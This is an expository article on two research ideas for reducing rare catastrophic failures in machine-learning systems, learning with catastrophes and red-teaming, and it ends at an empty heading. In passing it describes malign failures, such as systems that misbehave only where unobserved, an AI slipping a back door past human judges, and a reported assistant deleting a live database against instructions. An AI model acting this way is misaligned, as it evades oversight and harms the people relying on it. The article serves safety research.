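# Red-teaming machine-learning systems and learning with catastrophes: two methods for reducing rare severe failures

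## Why good average performance leaves rare severe failures

Learning with catastrophes and red-teaming are related approaches to making machine-learning systems avoid rare but severe failures. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), described both in 2016. Learning with catastrophes is a formal setting in which a system must perform well without causing even one catastrophe. Red-teaming means searching for catastrophic failures before a system goes into use, so that its developers can train the system to avoid them.

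*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time". Its example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A car can be excellent by every ordinary measure and still do this very rarely, and the usual training for machine-learning systems does little to prevent it.

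### Average-case and worst-case performance

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable parameters. To train it, developers choose a loss, a score for how bad an output is, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over many examples. The examples come from an input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs reach the system. For the car, that might be streets, weather and traffic in the proportions found on the developer's test drives. Training lowers E[L(x)], the expected loss L on an input x drawn from the distribution, which measures average-case performance. Worst-case performance is the largest loss on any input the system could receive, however improbable.

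A system can perform well on average and still fail severely on rare occasions. Suppose we score each car trip from 0 to 1. One car drives perfectly except on one trip in a million, when it speeds through a residential street and scores 0, so its average is 0.999999. Another car never speeds but brakes slightly too early at every junction, which lowers its score by 0.001 on each trip, so its average is 0.999. Ranking the cars by average score favors the first, even though it will eventually kill somebody.

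Raising the penalty for a severe failure affects what the model learns only if the failure appears in the training data. If the penalty for speeding through a residential street is 10,000 points instead of one, the expected loss from speeding rises to 0.01 per trip, and the early-braking car scores better. But a training set of 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million failure.

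The tests that developers run on finished systems have a similar weakness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are language models that act through other software, for instance by editing files or managing databases. Benchmarks for agents mostly report the mean success rate, which counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. (An AI assistant from the company Replit did delete a live database, against instructions.) Rabanser and colleagues therefore built a separate safety score from the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does. They kept this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging it in would obscure the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%. That seems right, though the safety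 score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on one task in a million would still score 0.999999.

Engineers often count reliability in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99.9% is three, and a failure rate of one in a million is six. Research habits don't encourage work on the later nines. Daniel Ziegler led the adversarial training team at the AI safety group Redwood Research. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he said that academics dislike benchmarks with scores close to the maximum because little room remains to tell one method from another.

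### How a small failure rate adds up

Call the failure rate ε: the probability of a catastrophe on one input drawn from a stated input distribution. A single use goes well with probability 1 − ε. If the uses are independent, n of them in a row all go well with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a fleet of cars makes n = 1,000,000 trips a day, and each trip has a probability ε = 10⁻⁶ of ending in catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is nε, or one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for small ε is very close to 1 − e^(−nε), or about 63%. The other 37% of days have none, but the average is still one a day because some days have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one catastrophe exceeds 99.9%.

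For the same fleet, the figures at lower failure rates are:

| Failure rate per trip | Expected catastrophes in a year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 365 | 63% | almost certain |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 | 1% | 97% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 | 0.01% | 4% |

To keep the yearly chance of a failure below 1%, the fleet would need a failure rate under about 3 in 100 billion trips. Rabanser and colleagues cite a roughly similar target from the US Federal Aviation Administration of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

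Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They generalise the formula to 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where each query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. A few queries are far riskier than the rest and often account for much of the total risk.

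Even large tests can miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models before release by having them respond to real conversations from earlier deployments. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it shows up is a little under 10%. A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is often rather high.

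Independence is a strong assumption when every car in the fleet runs the same software. If all the cars misread some style of road marking, a city that repaints its streets in that style overnight could have thirty catastrophes in one morning after a month with none. The long-run average would still be one a day, but most days would look fine, making the problem harder to notice, and a bad day would be much worse.

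### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

For many decisions, average performance is the right thing to care about. Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Early braking is a low-stakes problem. Passengers complain, the developer retrains the model, and the bad weeks in between matter little. Even a change in the input distribution does no lasting harm, since the system performs poorly for a while and then adapts.

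Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the value of the outcome, k the number of decisions made before retraining can take account of one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the system's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than an aligned model would, to the order of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per decision shrinks as T grows. If the number of decisions rises from ten thousand to a million, the total regret grows tenfold and the regret per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for convex losses, which have a single valley. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar holds for them.

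In a high-stakes setting, ρ can be too large for the bound to be reassuring. If one decision can kill someone, or do more harm than the system will ever do good, then ρk is no longer small compared with everything at stake, and the bound permits the outcome people most want to rule out. Retraining the system after it has killed a pedestrian does not undo the harm. Christiano therefore splits the alignment problem roughly into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. Explaining the second part to AXRP, Ziegler said that even a perfect method for judging a system's behavior may be too expensive to run on every decision once the system is in use, so the system itself has to make the right decision every time, or very nearly.

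A situation can be low-stakes in this sense and still be unsafe. Christiano worries about a world in which no single decision matters much, but things get worse through many small steps that nobody understands.

### Where rare failures come from

Some failures happen by chance on familiar inputs. A self-driving car that has driven down a street a thousand times can still mistake it for a main road because of an unusual run of sensor noise. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same query can get a different answer each time. Jones and colleagues found many queries with a small chance, often below 1%, of producing an unwanted behaviour, including some that the model almost always refuses. In ordinary traffic, failures can be more common than one would guess, at least for milder misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a web browser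 as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, or about one in 2,800.

Unfamiliar inputs pose a separate problem because ε describes performance on only one input distribution. A billion good trips in a dry city don't show how a car will handle snow. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, newly connected tools and seasonal habits among the things that change what users send to chatbots. Such a change can raise the failure rate overnight even if the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues distinguish these shifts from the effect of scale, since a large deployment will run into failures that a small test missed even when both draw on the same distribution.

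The compounding formula is no longer useful when people deliberately look for failures, because they aren't drawing inputs at random. Once someone knows of an input that would occur by chance only once in a billion trips, they can produce it whenever they want and share it with others. An adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail. Academics usually study adversarial examples for models that label images, where the attacker may change an image only by an amount too small for a person to see. Ziegler's team instead allowed any input and asked only whether it could cause one particular kind of failure. For the car, an attacker under the usual restriction might add a faint pattern to a 25 mph sign that makes the vision system read 65. Without the restriction, the attacker could also put up a fake sign.

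### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano also distinguished benign failures from malign ones by what the system is doing when it fails. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or in a way that suits an attacker. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. If a car speeds because it misread a sign, the failure is benign in this sense, even if the car crashes and kills someone. The failure is malign if the car has learned to pursue only short journey times and speeds only where it detects no cameras.

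Benign and malign failures can both be catastrophic, but Christiano thought the prospects for eliminating them differed. He doubted that anyone could eliminate benign failures in the worst case, or needed to. He compared them to security holes and human incompetence, which are dangerous mainly when the situation is already dangerous. He thought malign failures were less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case, but a threat in their own right because they systematically favour the system's goals over human ones. He conceded that the boundary is blurry. For example, if a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible plan for the one that best fits the prediction, a small and normally benign error in the prediction makes a powerful search work against the person.

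*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) draws a similar but not identical distinction, splitting a model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is random. On that account, failures that are mostly bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures that are mostly variance look like industrial accidents. But a car that misreads the same sign in the same way every morning fails consistently without having a wrong goal. Consistency is therefore at best a clue that a failure is malign, though it is easier to measure than malignity.

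### The origin of "red team"

Armies have long had some of their own people play the enemy, to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term's colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the early 19th-century Prussian army in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for its opponent. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead attributes the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. Both may be true if the Soviet Union happened to fit an existing convention. The term is American, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of it to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems, and the practice spread from there through computer security.

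The term "red-teaming" reached AI late. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in the field knew it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, apart from those with a military or security background, so Christiano's use of it in 2016 was early. They also complain that red-teaming used to mean questioning the assumptions behind a plan from the start, whereas AI companies now mostly use the term for finding flaws in a model they have already built. This criticism of how companies manage risk has some merit, but the narrower sense is the relevant one for rare severe failures. In that sense, a red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that deliberately searches for inputs on which a system fails. Random test drives would need about a million trips to encounter a one-in-a-million failure once, but a red team that suspects faded lane markings cause the failure can test the car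 on a street that has them.

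## How learning with catastrophes differs from standard learning

Christiano's model keeps most of the standard machine-learning setup but treats failure differently. A learner acts in a series of episodes, which for the self-driving car are trips. Each episode produces a transcript τ, the record of everything the car observed and did, and a reward r between 0 and 1, which might be higher for a quicker, more comfortable ride. The learner's main task is to quickly find a way of acting that earns high reward. *Learning with Catastrophes* treats supervised learning, in which a model learns to give each input its correct label, as the special case where a transcript holds a single input and a label.

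The model then adds a catastrophe oracle, which judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. Christiano's example is a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript. The analyst can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including one that never happened. Developers could write out a trip in which a ball rolls into the street at dusk and the car speeds up, and have the analyst judge it before the car makes any real trips. The car can't consult the oracle while driving, because an analyst wouldn't have time to review a decision such as a swerve. (Other researchers have since studied learners that may ask for help while they act.) The learner fails if a real trip ever produces a catastrophic transcript, regardless of how much reward it earned before.

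An algorithm's performance has two measures, the probability that a catastrophe occurs and the total reward if none does. Neither is very informative alone. A car that never leaves the garage has a catastrophe probability of zero but earns no reward, and a reckless car may earn a high reward on the runs where it avoids a catastrophe.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn reward, normally aims to match the best policy in some class Π. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far. Christiano weakens this goal slightly, to matching the best policy in Π that never makes a catastrophic decision. Suppose the fastest policy averages 0.95 by taking blind corners at speed, and the best policy that never does so averages 0.93. The learner then needs only 0.93. Writing c(τ) = 1 for a transcript that the oracle calls catastrophic, the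 aim over T episodes is to make

P(c(τᵢ) = 1 for some i ≤ T)

as small as possible, while the expected total reward without a catastrophe comes close to that of the best safe policy.

The setup described so far is the online version, in which every real episode counts from the start, as it would for a car that learns on public roads. In the batch version, which suits a car that trains in a simulator, the learner first gets many training episodes where catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its reward and catastrophe probability at test time matter. This version relies on the simulator containing the damage. *Online Learning 2*, an early follow-up that describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, also separates deployment from an exploration phase in which mistakes are tolerated, and warns that the separation fails if an AI system can escape its training simulation.

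### Comparison with the standard settings

| | Supervised learning | Online learning | Reinforcement learning | Learning with catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where inputs come from | One fixed distribution | Anywhere, even an opponent | An environment that responds to actions | An environment that may do anything |
| What the learner finds out | Correct labels for the training examples | The loss after each decision | The reward for actions it has tried | Rewards, and verdicts on real or invented transcripts |
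| Measure of success | Low average loss on new inputs | Regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds | High expected reward | Low chance of catastrophe, and high reward if none occurs |
| Standard of comparison | The best model in a class | The best fixed decision in hindsight | The best policy in a class | The best policy in a class that never makes a catastrophic decision |
| Effect of one severe failure | One bad score among many | One loss of limited size | A low reward, often followed by a reset | Immediate loss |

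Christiano argues that standard learning settings typically offer no reliable way to avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. To avoid them with supervised learning, the inputs in deployment must come from the same distribution as the training data, and there must be enough data to include the rare dangerous cases. His model drops both requirements, but it needs a good oracle, a way to find the right transcripts to show the oracle, and the existence of a safe policy.

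Reinforcement learning comes closer, since its actions can have lasting effects. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the theory usually assumes either that no action is irreversible or that the agent starts afresh in each episode, as when a simulator returns a crashed car to the depot. Researchers in safe exploration, who study how an agent can learn without doing damage, drop that assumption. They then face a problem that *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls fundamental, which is how to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In Christiano's model, the learner finds out from the oracle's verdicts on invented transcripts.

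The closest standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which describes an environment by its states, actions and rewards, adds a cost for unsafe events, and requires the expected total cost to stay below a threshold b. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) notes that a rare catastrophe can be modeled this way by giving it a cost of 1, but that the deep-learning methods of the time were built for frequent costs. Most work also sets b above zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects that a positive b is an arbitrary choice of acceptable risk. The amount of violation needed for learning to progress also varies widely, from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on simpler ones. Setting b = 0 requires that unsafe events never happen, and *SB-TRPO* calls that version of the problem significantly under-explored.

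Christiano's requirement is stricter even than b = 0, because a safe policy must avoid catastrophic transcripts whatever the environment does. Setting b = 0 only requires zero expected cost in one particular environment, and a policy that achieves this might still kill someone in a city with different road signs.

### Square-root regret in numbers

Online learning shows the difference most clearly, because its guarantees come as explicit formulas. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, measures regret over T rounds against the best fixed decision in hindsight, where Christiano's low-stakes bound used an aligned model:

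regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x),

where xₜ is the decision in round t and fₜ gives the loss for each possible decision in that round. An algorithm counts as good if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T even for the worst possible sequence of losses.

Suppose a car has N = 10 driving policies to choose from. Before each trip it picks one, and afterwards it finds out what every policy would have lost on that trip, on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm called Hedge gives each policy a weight and picks policies with probability proportional to weight. After each trip it multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that policy's loss and η is a small constant, so policies that do badly fade away. Hazan's theorem implies that the expected regret is at most ηT + (ln N)/η. The best choice of η turns this into 2√(T ln N), which gives:

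| Trips | Bound on total regret | Bound per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 303 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.003 |
| 100,000,000 | 30,349 | 0.0003 |

This is an excellent result if a loss of 1 means an uncomfortable ride. After a hundred million trips, the car is within 0.03% of the best policy, without any assumptions about traffic. But if a loss of 1 means a dead pedestrian, the same theorem allows about 30,000 more deaths than the best policy would have caused. As the number of trips grows, the guaranteed average gap per trip shrinks, but the total number of extra deaths allowed rises.

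That is a worst-case bound, and a much lower one holds if one of the policies never fails, as Christiano assumes. For losses that are either 0 or 1, Hazan proves that a similar algorithm choosing among N policies makes at most (1 + η)L + (ln N)/η mistakes in expectation, where L is the number made by the best policy and η is below ½. With L = 0 and η close to ½, the limit is about 5 mistakes for ten policies and about 28 for a million, however long the car drives. But even 5 is too many if the first is a catastrophe. The algorithm makes these mistakes because it can't reduce a dangerous policy's weight until that policy has failed. The oracle is valuable because it lets the policy fail in invented transcripts instead of on the road.

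Hazan also has to assume that losses are bounded. Otherwise, an opponent could make the first round's loss so large relative to later losses that the learner never recovers. Plaut and colleagues conclude more generally that the goal of sublinear regret "implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible". They replace the sum of losses with a product of probabilities. If μₜ is the chance of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all T rounds is μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. They require *subconstant* regret, meaning that the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe must approach that of a human mentor as T grows.

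Suppose that a learner makes T = 10,000 trips with the same small risk of catastrophe on each, and that the mentor never fails. With a risk of 1/√T, or 1%, the expected number of catastrophes is about a hundred, and survival is practically impossible. With a risk of 1/T, the chance of getting through is 37%. With a risk of 1/T², or one in a hundred million, it is 99.99%. The risk per trip goes to zero as T grows in all three cases, but the total risk goes to zero only in the last. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), adds that the total risk shrinks as the planned number of rounds (here, trips) increases, not as the rounds go by. A learner that has to last for a million trips must therefore be more careful on its first trip than one that has to last for a thousand.

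Recent safety arguments still depend on mistakes being recoverable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe to deploy. The argument relies on continued training to keep the system's error rate steady, and it holds only where an unacceptable outcome takes many bad actions. According to the paper, the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet that condition.

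### Why a huge penalty is not enough

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty for catastrophes, however large, has no effect if no catastrophe occurs in training. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

Trying a catastrophic action may not be enough to teach an agent to avoid it reliably. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In one condition, a person at first blocked every such move. The agent could then make the move but received a penalty much larger than any reward it could earn in an episode, so the move was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid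 the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero because it kept forgetting how bad the zone was and had to go back in to relearn this.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains why agents can relapse into catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Many agents train on a store of recent experience. As an agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, the old ones drop out of the store, and then nothing in the training data discourages the agent from causing them again. Even if an agent trains on its entire history, catastrophes make up a share of the data that shrinks towards zero. Lipton and colleagues gave their agents a second network with a permanent store of the states that had come shortly before a catastrophe, and penalised the agents for approaching similar states.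 This helps prevent forgetting, but agents still have to experience real catastrophes to fill the store. Developers can produce invented transcripts without harming anybody, and can keep them permanently.

Very large penalties also slow learning. *Online Learning 2* combines reward and catastrophic risk in a single payoff, and weights the risk more heavily the less of it people will tolerate. When the tolerance is very low, the payoffs span such a wide range that a standard algorithm needs a huge number of trials to tell a good option from a bad one. The paper proposes drawing extra training cases from a guess about where catastrophes are likely. If the guess is partly right, the number of trials depends on how good the guess is rather than on the tolerance. However, finding a guess that works for every option and input may be very difficult.

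The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that safety is "not merely another reward term", partly because violations can be unacceptable during training and may not fit a smooth numerical penalty. Christiano's model likewise scores an algorithm without converting catastrophes into points. The algorithm may still use negative rewards internally, and the one Christiano sketches gives catastrophic transcripts a reward of −1. This small penalty is enough because the training data includes the failures.

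### What the oracle has to judge

Christiano calls a transcript catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

A transcript is catastrophic only if the system made a bad decision, so harm alone isn't enough. If somebody falls from a bridge onto the bonnet of a car driving at 20 miles per hour, they may die, but the transcript isn't catastrophic. On a natural reading of the rule, a car that runs a red light at 65 miles per hour past a school has made a catastrophic decision even if the crossing was empty and nobody was hurt.

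Plausibility matters because developers can ask the oracle about transcripts that never happened. For example, every speed limit sign on a trip might change its number sixty times a second while the lidar detects fog in place of the road. No car drives well on those inputs, and training one to do so would waste effort. Plausibility is harder to judge in ordinary cases. Low sun on wet tarmac with faded lane markings is rare, but it happens, and a car should cope with it. If the oracle labels too many inputs implausible, it will miss real failures, but if it labels too few, it may set a standard that no policy can meet.

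A human can serve as the oracle for weak systems, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. Suppose the car company has an AI system write its software updates, and one update contains a subtle back door. The analyst sees tidy code that passes every test and marks the transcript as safe. Training then teaches the system that such updates are fine. Asking several analysts can correct one analyst's careless mistake, but it doesn't help with a back door that none of them can detect.

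Christiano proposes that the judge be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The team also needs a solution to what he calls informed oversight, the problem of finding out everything a system knows about how good its proposed action is. This looks circular, since training one system safely requires a more capable judge that is already safe. Christiano hopes to avoid the circularity through amplification, which builds a stronger judge by letting a person work with many copies of an AI system. Whether amplification works is an open question, and learning with catastrophes depends on it. Christiano seems to have kept some doubts about this part of the model. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, he wrote that people know how to define the low-stakes part of alignment but "don't know quite how to formulate catastrophes".

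One commenter, avturchin, suggested letting the agent learn to predict the oracle's verdicts and check its plans against those predictions when there's no time to consult the oracle. The agent would also prefer plans that stay acceptable after small changes, which would rule out drifting between two pedestrians. This gets around the ban on consulting the oracle, but the predictor is itself a machine-learning model and can be wrong on exactly the rare inputs where the agent needs it.

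### Is there always a safe policy?

The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what nature does. Without this assumption, the learner would have no achievable goal. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, called the assumption somewhat strong in a comment on *Learning with Catastrophes*.

His objection applies when the environment can do anything a computer can do and the oracle judges only outcomes, meaning what the agent observes. For any sequence of observations that the oracle would call catastrophic, some possible environment produces that sequence whatever the agent does. For example, an environment could show camera footage of a car hitting a pedestrian even if the agent brakes, parks or switches itself off. So no policy is safe in every possible environment.

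Shah saw two possible solutions. One is to limit what the environment can do, such as by requiring a parked car to stay where it is. The guarantee then covers only environments within those limits, and someone has to set them correctly. The other is to let the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as its observations. The commenter rmoehn replied that Christiano had already chosen the second option, since his oracle sees both and his first condition requires a bad decision.

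Having the oracle judge decisions repairs the argument, as long as it accepts at least one next action whenever all the car's decisions so far have been acceptable. A policy that always takes such an action never makes a catastrophic decision, whatever happens next. In the environment with the fixed footage, a car that brakes has done nothing wrong, so it passes.

The proviso makes the oracle's task difficult. If a car takes a blind corner at 60 miles per hour and finds a child in the road, there may be no acceptable action left. The oracle must then identify the decision to take the corner at that speed as the error. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their Atari experiments by using only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can prevent by changing course at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong often can't be prevented this way, because the decisive error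 came hundreds of frames earlier. An analyst needs to understand the game or the traffic much better to find such an error than to recognise a crash.

The guarantee also becomes weaker. Shah noted that the goal has changed from avoiding all catastrophes to avoiding those that could have been foreseen. People can still die in ways the car could not have predicted, and those deaths won't count as failures under the model. This is desirable to some extent because, as rmoehn pointed out, an agent that must never let any catastrophe happen would have reason to neglect its actual job and put its resources into predicting and preventing disasters. A delivery car, for example, might patrol for gas leaks instead of making deliveries. Shah still thought the post should have stated explicitly that the oracle needs to decide what an agent can be held accountable for. That seems fair, because much of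 the difficulty now lies in making that decision. To decide whether the car could have foreseen a crash, the analyst has to know what information the car had. If the car's infrared sensor detected a child but the analyst sees only the ordinary camera footage, the analyst will wrongly judge the crash unforeseeable.

Another drawback, which the exchange didn't cover, is that the oracle needs a level of risk above which a decision counts as catastrophic. Almost every action carries some foreseeable risk, and even a careful trip to the shops has a tiny chance of killing someone. So although the rule against bad decisions is absolute, the definition of a bad decision includes a tolerance, much like the threshold b that *SB-TRPO* calls arbitrary. An oracle can at least set the tolerance case by case, but nobody can determine the right value from observation alone because, as Plaut and colleagues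 note, people see whether a catastrophe happened and never its true probability.

### Whether a corrigible system needs this training

Shah also wondered whether explicit training against catastrophes was necessary. A corrigible system helps people stay in control, for example by accepting correction and letting them switch it off. He suggested that even a corrigible system of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice. If learning with catastrophes proved impossible or required too many resources, it might be fine to aim for corrigibility alone.

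Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that this gets the order wrong. Developers see a system's behaviour only on training and test inputs, so it can look corrigible on all of them and still do something malign after deployment. In Dai's view, training against catastrophes is part of what makes a system corrigible. Shah agreed, and said that Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures had made the point clearer to him.

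Dai's reply is convincing for malign failures. Corrigibility that holds only on familiar inputs is of little use, and making it hold on unfamiliar ones is the problem that learning with catastrophes describes. The reply doesn't extend to benign failures, because a car that accepts correction can still misread a speed limit sign. Shah's suggestion still has some practical value. If developers could train against only one kind of catastrophe, resistance to correction would be a sensible choice, because people can deal with many of the other failures themselves when a system accepts correction.

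### Redwood Research's definition of high-stakes reliability

Six years after Christiano's post, Redwood Research turned a similar idea into an experiment. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe the goal as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment, and define the setting by three components:

- a baseline system π, already trained, which takes an input x and produces an output y;
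- a catastrophe test c(x, y), which gives a yes or no for any pair of input and output;
- a measure of ordinary performance, R(π) = E[r(x, π(x))], where r scores a single output and the average runs over normal inputs.

Developers can apply the test to any new example during training, but it is too slow or expensive to run on every output in deployment. If they could run it on every output, they could use it to block the bad ones. The task is to modify π so that it has a much lower rate of catastrophes, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, without losing much ordinary performance.

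The test c plays the same role as Christiano's oracle, and neither definition allows the system to use it when acting. Ziegler and colleagues also keep catastrophes separate from the reward r, though they accept that the two could be combined by making r very negative for catastrophes. They separate them so that ordinary training can improve r while adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which a system fails and trains the system on them, focuses on the simpler yes-or-no question of whether behavior is catastrophic.

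In other respects the 2022 definition is more modest. It covers single inputs and outputs instead of long episodes, so nobody has to trace a crash back to an earlier decision. Failures during training do not count against the system, as in Christiano's batch version. Developers compare the resulting system with the one they started with instead of with the best safe policy. Although the stated goal is zero failures, the formal task is only to achieve a much lower failure rate. A stricter requirement may be unrealistic for now, since no technique can yet ensure the high reliability that critical domains require, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

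Ziegler and colleagues experimented with a program that continues stories. It took a three-sentence excerpt and added one more sentence. A "catastrophe" was any output in which a character was injured or an existing injury got worse. Human contractors served as the oracle. The team then trained a classifier to predict the contractors' judgments and used it to filter the program's outputs, much as avturchin had proposed.

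This choice of task removes most of the difficulties with the oracle and the safe policy. Contractors can recognise an injury in a sentence, so the judge is more capable than the system, and a story can always continue with a sentence in which nobody gets hurt. Neither condition holds for a car on a real street. The experiment could test how well a search for failures works when the rest of Christiano's model is in place, but it couldn't test whether a judge can recognise the failures of a system more capable than itself.

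## Training against the failures that a search finds

The oracle in Christiano's model can judge trips that never happened, so developers can look for a car's failures before they happen on the road. *Learning with Catastrophes* first describes an ideal method that would need unlimited computing power and unlimited access to the oracle, then replaces its search with one that developers could run.

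### The exhaustive search

The ideal method takes any online learning algorithm A and repeats two steps before each real episode:

1. Run A in every possible environment, and have the oracle judge each transcript.
2. If the oracle calls a transcript catastrophic, give it a reward of −1, put it into A's training data and repeat the search.

The real episode begins only when a complete search finds no failures. The car then can't fail on that trip, because the search has already tried every possible street, including the real one. If the car makes random choices, the search has to cover those too. After the trip, A learns from the reward it earned. This may change how it drives, so the search starts again before the next trip.

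### Why the loop stops

On every catastrophic transcript, A scores at least one point less than a safe policy, which would have earned 0 or more in the same environment. After n additions, A's regret against the safe policy is therefore at least n. But a competent online learner's regret grows more slowly than n. Suppose it is at most 10√n, even if the environment can depend on A's next move. Then n can't be larger than 10√n, so the search can find at most 100 catastrophes. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, the general limit on the number of additions is the time A needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

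A makes these mistakes during the search, where they only use up computing time, so a limit on their number is useful here, though it wasn't on real roads.

For example, suppose there are 2²⁰ candidate policies, a little over a million, and exactly one is safe. In each situation, a policy either brakes or drives on. The learner keeps a list of the candidates it hasn't ruled out and does whatever the majority of them would do. If the search finds a situation where the majority's choice is catastrophic, the learner removes every candidate that would make that choice, which is at least half the list. At most 2¹⁹ candidates remain after one catastrophe, 2¹⁸ after two, and one after 20. The safe policy never makes a catastrophic choice, so it must be the one that remains. The search can therefore find at most 20 catastrophes, whatever their order.

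This is the halving algorithm. *Experts and Bandits*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, proves that it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes when the class H of candidates contains a perfect one. A learner that follows one surviving candidate until it fails, instead of taking a majority vote, may rule out only that candidate each time and could need |H| − 1 catastrophes, or 1,048,575 in the example.

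Training a neural network looks more like following one candidate than taking a majority vote, since developers adjust a single network until it fits the examples. In practice, one example often changes a network's behaviour in many similar situations, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic. But even the better limit, for a majority vote, is weak for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so a vote among them could still need 16 billion catastrophes.

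Computer scientists use the same loop to write programs automatically. A learner proposes a program, and a verifier checks it against a formal specification and returns an input on which the program fails. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that the loop must end with a correct program if the class of candidates is finite and each counterexample rules out at least one of them. They give no such guarantee for infinite classes. They also prove that a learner given the smallest counterexample each time can't find any programs that it couldn't find from arbitrary counterexamples. By analogy, the search for a car's failures needn't find especially instructive crashes, although these could shorten the process. Program synthesis has a large advantage over driving because it starts with a written definition of correct behavior.

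### The cost of searching

Even when a learner needs very few examples, finding them may be impossible in practice. Suppose each input is a black-and-white picture ten pixels wide and ten high, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible pictures. Each candidate policy brakes for exactly one picture and drives on for all the others, and the safe policy is the one that brakes for the picture of a child. A learner that follows the majority of these policies always drives on. One catastrophe is enough to correct this, because the picture that causes it identifies the safe policy. But somebody has to find that picture, and going through them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

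A search might find the picture early by chance, but the final search has to try every input to establish that no failure remains. Real driving also has far more possible inputs than the example. A single camera frame contains millions of bits, and an environment has to specify how the street responds to the car over thousands of frames. If the oracle is a human analyst, a person also has to read each transcript. Christiano calls the exponential search the big problem with the algorithm.

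### The game between agent and adversary

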